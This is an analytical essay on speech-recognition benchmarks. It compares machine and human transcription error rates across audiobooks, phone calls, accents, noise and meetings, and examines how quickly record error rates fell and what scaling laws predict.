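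In image recognition, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that models' ranks on the mislabelled images in the ImageNet test changed drastically once people had corrected the labels. It suggests that the models may have overfitted to the test images or to noise in the training labels. Leaving out the mislabelled images changed the ranking little, since they were a small part of the test. On LibriSpeech's test-clean, words whose transcription is disputed may be a large share of the errors that the best systems still make.

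Reference errors can also bias comparisons between people and machines in the machines' favour. A human transcriber who has never studied LibriSpeech will write "anyone" every time and be marked wrong wherever the book has "any one". A recogniser trained on 960 hours of similar transcribed speech can learn when to split the word. If careful listeners were tested on test-clean today and scored 1.5%, a machine that scored 1.2% might recognise speech no better than they do.

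## How recognisers and people compare on other speech

In 2015, Baidu's recogniser Deep Speech 2 transcribed audiobooks about as accurately as paid workers did. Amodei and colleagues also tested both on accented and noisy recordings, and the workers did better on most of these.

| Recordings | Machine | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| British, Irish, Australian, New Zealand and South African accents | 13.56 | 8.15 |
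| Accents from non-English-speaking Europe | 17.55 | 12.76 |
| Indian accents | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| Newspaper sentences read in a quiet place | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| The same sentences in real noise | 21.79 | 11.84 |
| Similar sentences with noise added by computer | 45.05 | 31.33 |

(WER in per cent.)

Baidu took its accented clips, 1,024 for each group of accents, from VoxForge, a site where volunteers upload recordings of themselves reading. The noisy clips came from the CHiME competition, for which people read *Wall Street Journal* sentences on a bus, in a café, on a street and in a pedestrian area. The machine and the workers made about as many errors as each other on the quiet versions, but real noise multiplied the machine's errors by 6.5 and the workers' by 3.4.

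These comparisons favour the workers, because Baidu again kept the better of two transcripts for each clip. By the same rough calculation as for LibriSpeech, a single worker would have had a WER of up to 9% on American and Canadian accents and up to 18% in real noise. A single worker in 2015 might therefore have done no better than the machine on these accents, but would have beaten it in noise.

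The machine's tie with human workers on Indian accents is unimpressive, because the workers got more than a fifth of the words wrong. Most of them lived in the United States, and listeners from Delhi would presumably have done much better.

Baidu's test on short Mandarin voice queries also shows that the result depends heavily on which people the machine is compared with. One person transcribed 250 queries with an error rate of 9.7%, against 5.7% for the machine. On 100 queries that five people transcribed together, their error rate was 4.0% and the machine's was 3.7%.

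### Black and white speakers in the United States

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested five commercial recognisers on 19.8 hours of interviews from five US cities. They matched the Black and white speakers on age and gender. The average WER was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers, and all five recognisers had a large gap. The recognisers were developed by Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and there were 73 Black and 42 white speakers, according to Digital Watch's *Speech recognition systems present racial disparities, study finds*.

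The gap between Black and white speakers was far wider in the worst transcripts than in the averages. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that, across thousands of samples of about 15 seconds each, the recognisers got at least half of the words wrong in more than 20% of the Black speakers' samples and fewer than 2% of the white speakers'. Error rates were highest for Black men, and the gap was wider for people who used more African American Vernacular English.

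A dialect's grammar and vocabulary can cause recognition errors, and so can its pronunciation. To separate these causes, Koenecke and colleagues compared identical phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The gap in error rates was just as large. Since a language model scores the same words in both cases, they attributed the gap to the acoustic models and recommended more varied training speech.

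This comparison was between groups of speakers and did not include human transcribers. People who don't know a dialect also make more errors transcribing it, as Baidu's workers did with Indian accents, so a WER of 35% does not by itself show that the machines are worse than people. To find out, someone would have to score human transcribers on the same interviews, ideally some who grew up with the dialect and some who didn't.

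### Fifty calls to call centres

By 2020, research groups had reported WERs of about 5% on the Switchboard part of Hub5'00 and 9% on the CallHome part. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) doubted that such scores carried over to ordinary business calls. Most of the team worked at Avaya, which sells call-centre technology. They ran three commercial recognisers on Hub5'00 and on 50 real calls containing 2.2 hours of speech. Two professional annotators wrote the reference transcripts for the calls.

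| Recogniser | Call-centre calls | Switchboard part | CallHome part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.9 | 11.62 | 17.69 |
| B | 19.2 | 11.45 | 18.6 |
| C | 16.5 | 10.2 | 15.85 |

(WER in per cent.)

Szymański and colleagues concluded that people "grossly over-estimated" the state of the art, but their table supports a narrower claim. The real calls were much harder than the Switchboard part but only slightly harder than CallHome, where the three WERs were 0.2 to 0.7 points lower. More surprisingly, the commercial recognisers had about twice the published WER on Hub5'00 itself.

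They say this is because the recognisers received five-minute stretches of audio without the reference segmentation that research systems use, and because commercial products use general language models, while research groups usually train theirs on text that resembles the test. Errors in the reference transcripts and strict scoring rules probably contributed too, as Faria and colleagues later found for other commercial services.

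The WER on the call-centre recordings varied with the subject of the call. It was 21–22% on travel bookings and 14–17% on calls to one of two insurance businesses. Booking calls contain more dates, prices, places and company names, which are hard for a general language model to predict.

For legal reasons, Szymański and colleagues could not release the calls or name the recognisers, so nobody else can repeat the test. They also don't report how often their two annotators disagreed, which would have provided a rough human baseline.

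### Equal on test-clean and far apart elsewhere

A fairer test of whether a LibriSpeech score carries over to other speech keeps the recogniser's design constant and changes only its training data. In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020) at Facebook trained the same 270-million-parameter network separately on each of five public speech collections, then once more on all five together.

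| Training speech | test-clean | test-other | TED talks | Switchboard part | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 20.0 | 21.6 |
| Switchboard and Fisher | 6.2 | 18.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 40.5 |
| All five collections | 2.0 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 10.9 |

(WER in per cent, with a language model suited to each test set. Common Voice consists of sentences that volunteers read aloud, with very mixed recording quality.)

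The network trained on LibriSpeech alone and the one trained on everything both had a word error rate of 2.0% on test-clean. On the Switchboard part, however, the LibriSpeech network made nearly four times as many errors as the other.

Likhomanenko and colleagues also tested which public test set best predicted a network's WER on an in-house set of social-media videos. TED talks did best, with an r² of 0.9. When they put all the test sets into one regression that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, test-clean got a weight of zero. This is weaker evidence than the identical scores of 2.0%, because the regression was fitted to only six networks and the method will also drop a useful test set if another one carries the same information.

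The network trained on all five collections needed little extra training to adapt to new material. Its WER on the "noisy" videos was 19.3%, compared with 16.2% for a network trained on 5,000 hours of such videos. One hour of extra training on the videos lowered the first network's WER to 16.3%. A bad score on unfamiliar speech may therefore reflect a lack of exposure more than a lack of ability.

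### Whisper and a person called Alec

OpenAI's *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) bases its argument about human parity on lack of exposure. It points out that a recogniser usually trains on recordings much like those in the test, while a human transcriber does not. The test therefore measures how well the machine handles familiar kinds of recording but how well the person handles unfamiliar ones. A machine can beat people on that test and still make more errors than them on almost all other speech.

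They wanted a recogniser that takes the test as people do. They trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web that came with transcripts, and used none of the training recordings that accompany the test sets. Then they compared it with other recognisers by a measure called effective robustness. Let x be a system's WER on LibriSpeech and y its average WER on other test sets. Let β(x) be the average that one would expect elsewhere from a system with score x, judging by ordinary systems. Then

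$$\text{effective robustness} = \beta(x) - y$$

Positive effective robustness means a system does better on unfamiliar speech than its LibriSpeech score would suggest. "Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" directly compares Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that has the same WER on test-clean.

| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 2.7 | 2.7 |
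| LibriSpeech test-other | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| TED talks | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| European Parliament speeches | 17.9 | 7.3 |
| Switchboard part | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| CallHome part | 34.8 | 17.6 |
| Interviews with African American speakers (CORAAL) | 35.6 | 16.2 |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 37.0 | 16.9 |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6 | 36.4 |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8 | 25.5 |
| Average of 13 sets other than test-clean | 29.3 | 12.8 |

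(WER in per cent.)

If wav2vec 2.0's WER on the other sets is what one would expect from a recogniser with a WER of 2.7% on test-clean, Whisper's effective robustness is 29.3 − 12.8, or 16.5 points. The smallest version of Whisper had a WER of 6.7% on test-clean, more than twice wav2vec 2.0's, but it did about as well on the other sets as the best recogniser trained on LibriSpeech.

The comparison favours Whisper in some ways. The wav2vec 2.0 system ran without an external language model, and Radford and colleagues wrote their text normalisation rules while inspecting Whisper's output. When they compared these rules with another group's, they found that theirs lowered Whisper's WER noticeably more than other systems' on Switchboard, CallHome and newspaper sentences. But these advantages can't explain a two-to-one gap across a dozen test sets.

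Whisper handles many kinds of speech, but it isn't necessarily the best system for any particular kind. A year earlier, IBM's specialised recogniser had a WER of 4.3% on the Switchboard part of the test set, compared with Whisper's 13.8%. That difference is too large to come from scoring alone.

The two meeting rows come from the same collection. Whisper's WER more than doubles when one microphone across the room replaces the headsets. Its difficulty with meetings seems to come mostly from the room and the overlapping voices, rather than from the words people use.

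Radford and colleagues also compared recognisers with a person, using word error rates on an easy LibriSpeech set and the average across Common Voice, TED talks and recordings of dinner parties. Recognisers trained on LibriSpeech matched or beat the person on LibriSpeech's audiobooks but made about twice as many errors as the person on the other recordings. The error rates of the best Whisper models fell within the 95% confidence interval for the person's.

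The figure labels this person "Alec", presumably Alec Radford, the paper's first author. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in Alec's own error rate, not the differences between people, which can be large, as the earlier listening tests showed. The LibriSpeech recognisers fell so far short of Alec that one person is enough to show they were brittle, but establishing that Whisper was level with people in general would take more than one.

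To compare Whisper with professional transcribers, Radford and colleagues sent 25 recordings to five commercial services, including scripted and unscripted broadcasts, telephone and internet calls, and meetings. Four services used only human transcribers, and their WER was only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth used human transcribers with computer assistance, and its WER was 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's.

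The human lead of a fraction of a percentage point was small relative to Whisper's WER, which was 8.4% on the full collection from which the 25 recordings came. With so few recordings of such different kinds, the lead could easily be chance. The services did ordinary paid work, as Microsoft's vendor had in 2016, and by that standard Whisper in 2022 was about level with professionals on a realistic mixture of recordings. Its result matters more than the 2016 one for anyone who wants to use a recogniser, because nobody had tuned Whisper to the material.

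### Sentences in noise

Researchers who study hearing have compared people with recognisers more often than speech engineers have, mostly on single sentences with added noise. They state the amount of noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At 10 decibels the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 they are equally strong.

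Radford and colleagues added crowded-pub chatter to LibriSpeech's test-clean recordings and compared Whisper with 14 recognisers trained on LibriSpeech. Many of the 14 beat Whisper at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, where the noise is barely audible, but all of them did worse than Whisper below 10 decibels.

*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native speakers of British English with small and large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. Some sentences had pub noise in the background, and others had steady noise with the same mix of frequencies as speech. According to the University of Zurich, where Chodroff works, Whisper's large-v3 model did better than the listeners in all conditions except pub noise, where it matched them. In Baidu's test nine years earlier, people made about half as many errors as the machine in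 real noise.

Whisper also does well with foreign accents in noise. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) tested four recognisers on people speaking a second language, and only Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners.

In both studies, people and Whisper made different kinds of errors. Patman and Chodroff's listeners tended to write down the fragments they had caught, nearly always in grammatical English. Whisper produced complete sentences and filled the gaps with completely wrong words, while wav2vec 2.0 often wrote gibberish in the worst noise. In the second-language study, too, Whisper's answers diverged more from people's as the noise increased. The same contrast between leaving words out and writing wrong ones appeared on Hub5'00, and noise seems to exaggerate it. Even at equal WERs, errors are easier to notice in fragments, because a reader can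 see that something is missing.

Whisper tends to complete sentences, which suggests that it relies heavily on context. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, tested this with material from hearing clinics, including sentences whose words can't be guessed from one another. They measured the speech reception threshold, the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener gets half of the words right, so a lower threshold is better. On unpredictable sentences in American English, the largest Whisper model had the threshold of a person with mild hearing loss.

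Whisper's threshold was 4.9 decibels worse in German than in English. In rooms with echoes, where Hoffner and colleagues tested only German, Whisper needed speech to be at least 5.9 decibels louder relative to the noise than people with normal hearing did, so people could cope with nearly four times as much noise power. If the penalty for German is the same in an echoing room, the gap for English would be about one decibel, but they did not measure it. They estimate that Whisper could beat listeners with normal hearing on American English in a room without echoes.

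A conference abstract from the University of Maryland describes a test that also removes the words. It repeats a classic experiment in which listeners identify single speech sounds in noise. To match people, two networks, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, needed the noise to be 12 decibels lower, or about one-sixteenth of the power. Both networks are older than the best current recognisers, so the gap may have narrowed.

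These results resemble what Lippmann found in the 1990s, when people had a large advantage on speech with no helpful context. Whisper now transcribes sentences that make sense more accurately than ordinary listeners do, at least in steady noise. People seem to have kept some of their advantage in hearing the sounds themselves, which matters for names, numbers and addresses because context does little to predict them.

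### Meetings, earnings calls and conversation in 2026

The *Open ASR Leaderboard* has the broadest recent scores for English. Its main ranking averages WER over eight test sets of short clips. These include the two LibriSpeech test sets and others drawn from meetings, earnings calls, financial meetings, TED talks, parliamentary speeches, and a mixture of podcasts, audiobooks and YouTube videos. A separate ranking uses whole recordings of earnings calls, TED talks and the CORAAL interviews with African American speakers.

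| System | Short clips | Long recordings |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83 | 7.32 |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21 | 8.34 |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42 | 9.73 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32 | 10.7 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63 | 11.2 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44 | 11.2 |

(Average WER in per cent, March 2026.)

Cohere's recogniser has the lowest WER on short clips. If its LibriSpeech scores on other leaderboards are right, its average over the other six test sets is about 6.6%, or five times its score on test-clean.

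In 2022, Radford and colleagues found that increasing Whisper's training speech from about 54,000 to 681,000 hours lowered its average English WER by only one point, from 10.9% to 9.9%. They suggested that Whisper might be approaching the human level, or that it had not trained for long enough. The best systems now make 27% fewer errors than Whisper Large v3 on short clips and 35% fewer on long recordings. This favours the second explanation, although some of the newer systems may have trained on recordings from the same collections as the tests.

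A recogniser that scores well on clips may not score well on whole recordings. NVIDIA's Canary Qwen makes 24% fewer errors than Whisper on clips but just as many on long recordings. Recognisers have to cut long recordings into pieces and join the results, and some do this better than others. Long recordings also contain more false starts and repetitions. The leaderboard's normalisation removes "uh" and "um" before scoring, but a system that tidies "we we went" into "we went" is presumably still marked as missing a word wherever the reference is verbatim.

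These averages don't show whether the racial gap found in 2020 has closed, because neither Whisper's score on the CORAAL interviews nor the leaderboard's average over long recordings includes matched white speakers. Whisper's WER on CORAAL was less than half of wav2vec 2.0's in 2022, so recognition of Black speakers has clearly improved. But if the WERs for both groups had halved since 2020, the WER for Black speakers would still be nearly twice that for white speakers.

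*FA-Bench* (Chu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes newer figures for ordinary conversation, although it mainly covers how precisely software can time words. It reports WERs for current recognisers on two older American collections. TIMIT contains single sentences read aloud, and Buckeye contains conversational speech.

| Recogniser | Read, clean | Read, degraded | Conversation, clean | Conversation, degraded |
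|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.0 | 2.4 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 2.7 | – | 10.3 | 12.3 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet | 2.4 | 3.5 | 11.0 | 15.3 |
| Google Chirp 2 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 13.1 | 18.5 |

(WER in per cent. "Degraded" is the average over added noise, music, background voices and simulated room echo.)

All four make at least three times as many errors on clean conversation as on clean reading. For Qwen3-ASR, the degradations add only 0.4 points on read sentences, but moving from reading to conversation adds 8.2. Moderate noise, which people handled far better than recognisers in 2015, now adds far fewer errors than conversational speech does.

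Some of the 10% may not be misrecognition. Chu and colleagues lower-cased the transcripts and restored words that speakers had said while laughing, but they don't describe rules for hesitations or half-finished words, and several of the recognisers leave these out. Buckeye's test set has only eight speakers, so small differences between recognisers mean little.

### Where there is a human score to compare with

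| English speech | Latest comparison told here | Who made fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2015 workers, 2026 machines | Machines, against hurried workers |
| Calls between strangers | 2022 | Best research machine, against commercial services |
| Sentences in steady noise | 2024 | Whisper |
| Sentences in pub noise | 2024 | Level |
| Second-language speakers in noise | 2024 | Whisper level or ahead |
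| Unpredictable sentences in noise | 2025 | People with normal hearing |
| Mixed broadcasts, calls and meetings | 2022 | Nearly level, people slightly ahead |
| Various native accents, read aloud | 2015 | People, with the better of two transcripts |

The rows for accents and for mixed recordings are the most likely to be out of date. The system that made more errors than Baidu's workers on accented speech is eleven years old. The best systems of 2026 make about a third fewer errors than a later version of Whisper, the system that nearly matched the professionals in 2022. If that improvement carried over to the same 25 recordings, Whisper's WER of around 8% would fall by nearly three points. The best of the five services was only 1.15 points ahead of Whisper, so today's systems would make fewer errors than all of them.

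The studies above give machine scores but no human scores for meetings on their own, earnings calls, call centres and African American speech. *FA-Bench* also gives no human score for conversation, which makes its WER of 10% on Buckeye hard to judge. In the Linguistic Data Consortium's comparison, quick human transcripts of telephone calls differed from each other by almost as much. The recordings and transcription rules were different, but the result is a reason not to take the 10% as proof that people would do better on Buckeye.

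## How fast error rates fell, and what the curves can predict

The lowest published WERs on Switchboard and LibriSpeech fell quickly for a few years and then much more slowly. A halving time puts a number on this. If the best WER falls from W₁ to W₂ in t years, and by the same percentage each year, it halves every

$$T = \frac{t \,\ln 2}{\ln(W_1 / W_2)}$$

years. On the Switchboard part, the record fell from 8.0% in May 2015 to 5.8% in February 2017. These dates are 1.75 years apart and ln(8.0/5.8) is 0.32, so the halving time is 1.75 × 0.69 / 0.32, or about 3.8 years. From there to IBM's 4.3% in May 2021, it is 9.8 years.

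| Test set | From | To | Halving time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard part | 19.3 (March 2000) | 8.0 (May 2015) | 11.9 |
| | 8.0 (May 2015) | 5.8 (February 2017) | 3.8 |
| | 5.8 (February 2017) | 4.3 (May 2021) | 9.8 |
| CallHome part | 31.4 (March 2000) | 14.1 (May 2015) | 13.1 |
| | 14.1 (May 2015) | 11.0 (February 2017) | 4.9 |
| | 11.0 (February 2017) | 6.8 (May 2021) | 6.1 |
| test-clean | 5.33 (December 2015) | 1.4 (October 2020) | 2.5 |
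| | 1.4 (October 2020) | 1.11 (April 2026) | 16 |
| test-other | 13.25 (December 2015) | 2.6 (October 2020) | 2.1 |
| | 2.6 (October 2020) | 2.19 (October 2026) | 24 |

(WER in per cent.)

These halving times depend heavily on the endpoints. Using the 5.9% that Microsoft first announced in October 2016 changes the two later halving times on the Switchboard part to 3.2 and 10.0 years. On test-clean, the Conformer's 1.9% of May 2020 is another reasonable turning point, with halving times of 3.0 years before it and 7.6 after. Google published its 1.4% to one decimal place, so rounding alone could put the 16-year halving time anywhere between 14 and 20 years. Ending at FireRedAudio's 0.67% instead of 1.11% reduces it to 5.5 years.

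At the time, the faster progress of the middle period on Switchboard looked likely to last. In Speech Technology's *Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy*, IBM's Michael Picheny says that improvements of this size "used to take many years". The article reports that IBM's error rate fell from 6.9% to 5.5% over the previous year, a halving time of 3.1 years. IBM's own 2016 paper gives the starting rate as 6.6%, which makes the halving time 3.8 years.

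Extrapolating from the years before deep networks would have missed how fast error rates later fell. Cambridge's combined system scored 16.4% in April 2002, and Microsoft's first deep network scored 16.1% in August 2011. At that pace, halving the error rate would take 350 years, but it then halved in less than four. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes three shapes that record curves take: steady growth, a plateau, and a plateau followed by a burst; the last two look the same until the burst begins.

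### Error, log error and accuracy

The choice of vertical axis changes what a reader sees in the same three scores.

| Switchboard part | May 2015 | February 2017 | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER (%) | 8.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 minus WER | 92.0 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| Halvings since May 2015 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

On a plot of error rate, progress slows sharply after 2017, from 1.3 points a year to 0.35. The slowdown looks milder on a plot of log error, where a constant halving time appears as a straight line. Errors fell by a little over a quarter both before and after 2017, but the second drop took about two and a half times as long. On a plot of accuracy from 0 to 100, the improvement is hard to see because the line rises by only 3.7 points in six years.

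A straight line through the first two points reaches zero errors in autumn 2021 on the plain plot and 2.7% in May 2021 on the log plot. The log extrapolation is more sensible because it never predicts a negative error rate, but it was still wrong by a factor of 1.6. If the error rate on test-clean had kept halving every three years, as it did up to the Conformer, it would have reached about 0.5% by April 2026, less than half of what Alibaba's system scored.

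### Why the fall slowed

One explanation for the slowdown is that the easy errors went first. In a made-up example, a system has an 8% WER, of which 6 points come from ordinary speech and 2 from mumbling and bad phone lines. Errors on the ordinary speech halve every 2 years, and the rest halve every 10. The total WER falls to 2.1% after six years and 1.0% after twelve. Its halving time grows from 3.1 years in the first six years to 5.4 in the next six, even though errors on each kind of speech keep falling at the same rate as before. Any test set that mixes easy and hard material will tend to behave like this.

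Errors in the reference transcripts would also slow the curve, because they put a floor under the score. If the floor is f, the WER to track is W − f, and the formula becomes

$$T_f = \frac{t \,\ln 2}{\ln\big((W_1 - f)/(W_2 - f)\big)}$$

When Faria and colleagues corrected the reference for the Switchboard part, the WERs of the six machine transcripts fell by 1.7 to 2.4 points, which gives an estimate of f.

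| Assumed floor | May 2015 to February 2017 | February 2017 to May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| 1.7 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.1 |

(Floor in percentage points, halving times in years.)

Subtracting the floor makes progress look faster in both periods but removes little of the slowdown. Without a floor, the second halving time is 2.6 times the first, and with the highest plausible floor it is still 2.1 times. The two would be equal only if the floor were about 4.1%, which would mean that nearly all of the "errors" in IBM's 4.3% were mistakes in the reference. Correcting those mistakes still left an error rate of 2.7%.

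On test-clean the floor could explain much more, but nobody has measured it. Amodei and colleagues thought that label errors in the test sets they used were "rarely more than 1%". With a floor of exactly 1.0% and the Conformer as the turning point, the halving time is 1.95 years both before and after May 2020, so there is no slowdown. This is weak evidence, because when the assumed floor is close to the latest score, tiny changes to it can produce almost any trend. A floor of 0.5%, for example, gives halving times of 2.5 years before the turning point and 4.9 years after. With Google's 1.4% as the turning point, a floor of 1.0% still leaves a slowdown, with the halving time rising from 1.4 to 3.0 years. FireRedAudio has also already scored below 1.0%, perhaps by copying some of the reference's mistakes. The floor should therefore be estimated by auditing the test set rather than by fitting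 the curve.

Researchers may also have stopped trying to set records. A record is the best of many attempts, so fewer attempts produce fewer records even if the technology keeps improving. Tüske and colleagues described their 2021 result as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark" and proposed, as future work, reaching the same accuracy with less transcribed speech, which would not lower the record error rate.

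The CallHome figures suggest that the systems had not stalled. For the same recognisers, the time taken to halve the error rate rose from 4.9 to 6.1 years on CallHome, but from 3.8 to 9.8 years on the Switchboard part. CallHome had more errors left to remove in 2017, which is consistent with both the mixture of easy and hard speech and an error floor.

For LibriSpeech, tracking general-purpose recognisers rather than record holders can provide a similar check. Deep Speech 2, Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus were all built for many kinds of speech, whereas the systems that set the 2020 records were trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks.

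| General-purpose recognisers | test-clean | test-other |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2 (December 2015) to Whisper-large-v3 (November 2023) | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Whisper-large-v3 to Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus (April 2026) | 3.5 | 3.5 |

(Halving times in years.)

The decline in this series speeds up slightly. The series has only three points, and the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI kept LibriSpeech's training recordings out of the original Whisper's training data, while Alibaba may have used them. Still, the series suggests that much of the plateau on LibriSpeech arose because specialist systems reached low error rates early, and general systems took five years to match them.

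### What more data and larger models bought

Recognisers improve through more data, more computing power and better methods, not through the passage of time itself. Researchers can measure the effects of data and computing power directly by training the same design several times with different amounts of each. Amodei and colleagues trained a network of 68 million parameters on random samples of their English collection and tested each version on an ordinary and a noisy development set.

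| Hours of training speech | Ordinary set | Noisy set |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 |
| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 |
| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 |
| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 |

(WER in per cent.)

They summarise this as a power law in which the WER falls by about 40% for every tenfold increase in data:

$$\text{WER} \propto D^{-0.22}$$

where D is the number of hours, since 10<sup>−0.22</sup> is 0.6. At that rate, halving the WER takes about 23 times as much speech.

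The summary fits the second tenfold increase in data well (39% fewer errors on the ordinary set) but not the first (53% fewer). The exponent shrinks with each step in the table, from 0.33 over the first to 0.17 over the last. The fixed size of the network may partly explain this, because a small network eventually can't learn any more from additional data. When Amodei and colleagues varied the network's size instead, increasing it from 18 to 100 million parameters lowered the WER of one design from 10.59% to 7.78%. They also suspected that the variety of speakers, microphones and surroundings matters as much as the number of hours, but they lacked the labels to test this.

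The 40% rule gives a surprisingly good estimate even far beyond its data. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR trained on about 20 million hours in its main joint stage, some 1,700 times as much as Deep Speech 2. By the rule, 19% of the errors should remain, which would reduce Deep Speech 2's error rates on the two LibriSpeech test sets from 5.33% to 1.0% and from 13.25% to 2.6%. Alibaba's system scored 1.23% and 2.19%. The amount of training data doubled about once a year over the slightly less than eleven years between the two systems. At that pace, the rule implies that error rates halve every 4.5 years, in the same range as for the general-purpose systems above.

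Some of this agreement must be luck. The Conformer scored 1.9% with 960 hours, a twelfth of Baidu's data, while the rule would have predicted about 9%. Better methods had cut errors by a factor of five without extra recordings. Alibaba's system had both those methods and more data, so it would have scored far below 1% if the two gains had multiplied. By then, extra hours evidently reduced errors much less, at least on audiobooks.

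Two years after Deep Speech 2, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), another Baidu team, repeated the experiment more carefully in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They looked for the best network size at each amount of data, up to the full 11,940 hours. They measured the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, and used no external language model. The exponent was −0.299, so ten times as much data halved the error. Small networks stopped improving early, at around 170 hours for one with 1.7 million parameters and around 860 for one with 6 million.

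Hestness and colleagues found the same exponent for two quite different designs, Deep Speech 2 and a network with attention. In the other fields they studied, better architectures also lowered the curve without making it steeper. If this holds in general, a new method helps as much as multiplying the training data by a fixed factor, and someone who knows the exponent can forecast the rest of the curve. The researchers expect the curve to flatten eventually, when mislabelled examples and real ambiguity prevent further improvement, but none of their real applications had reached that point.

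In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), members of the same team, used the exponent to project what it would take to lower the character error rate from 9.5% to a target of 4%. They estimated that it would require 33 times as much data and a network 6.6 times as large, and that each pass through the data would take about three months on one processor. Their published exponent and error rates imply only about 20 times as much data, a difference they don't explain. Either amount was attainable. If they started from Baidu's 12,000 hours, 33 times as much is about 400,000 hours, and Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours three years later.

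**A power law with a floor.** Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, put the floor into the formula. They worked at Amazon and trained networks on up to 23,000 hours of untranscribed voice commands. The networks had to predict the next ten slices of the sound's spectrum, and the loss L measured how far off they were:

$$L(D) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{D_C}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

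D<sub>C</sub> and α are fitted constants, and L<sub>∞</sub> is the "irreducible" loss that no amount of data removes. A similar formula applies to the number of parameters. Droppo and Elibol needed 14 times as much data or 25 times as many parameters to cut the part of the loss above L<sub>∞</sub> by 5%. Two kinds of network, an LSTM and a transformer, approached the same L<sub>∞</sub>, which they take as a hint that it comes from the recordings and not from the model.

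We can infer little about transcription from that floor, however. A network can't predict which word a speaker will choose next, so it can't predict the sound either, but a recogniser only has to identify words already spoken. Droppo and Elibol left the link to recognition accuracy for later work.

*OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on WER. It trained 13 recognisers with 0.25 to 18 billion parameters on up to 360,000 hours of public speech in 150 languages, changing only the model size or the data. For a single language, WER closely followed a power law in model size, with an R² of about 0.95. The amount of training speech predicted differences between languages much less well, with an R² of about 0.5.

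On six English collections, the average word error rate fell from 12.1% to 6.3% as the models grew from 0.25 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the drop came by 2 billion parameters. Growing from 2 to 9 billion removed 11% of the remaining errors, about half of what the average slope over the whole range would predict.

| Model | Training speech (hours) | test-clean | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
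| 1 billion parameters | 180,000 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 17.5 |
| 9 billion | 180,000 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 15.8 |
| 18 billion | 180,000 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| 18 billion | 360,000 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 15.0 |

(Error rates in per cent.)

Doubling the parameters and then the data did not reduce errors on test-clean and reduced them slightly on Korean. Mistakes in the reference transcripts don't explain the lack of progress on test-clean, since other systems have scored well below 1.9%. Chen and colleagues fit a power law with no constant term, so their formula would predict steady improvement here too.

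Experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model support the old suspicion that the variety of training data matters as well as the amount. Recognition of Korean, Polish and Dutch stopped improving somewhere between 22,000 and 180,000 hours drawn from the same mixture. Adding 180,000 hours from a different source produced large gains in all three languages, so a forecast based only on hours would have missed both the plateau and the gains that followed.

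### Charts that set Switchboard beside other tests

Many readers know the Switchboard scores only as one line in a chart of overall AI progress. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues drew the original chart in *Dynabench* (2021) to argue for tests that people keep updating. They write that machines once took decades to pass estimates of human performance, but now take only a few years on newer tests. *Dynatask* (2022) repeats the point with examples, giving several years for MNIST (handwritten digits), Switchboard and ImageNet, and about one year for the language tests SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE.

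The chart spread widely. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) relabels the Switchboard line "Speech recognition", although Switchboard tests only the transcription of telephone calls. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an expert panel's interim report, includes a similar chart, *Performance of AI models on various benchmarks from 1998 to 2024*, which also uses Switchboard to represent speech recognition.

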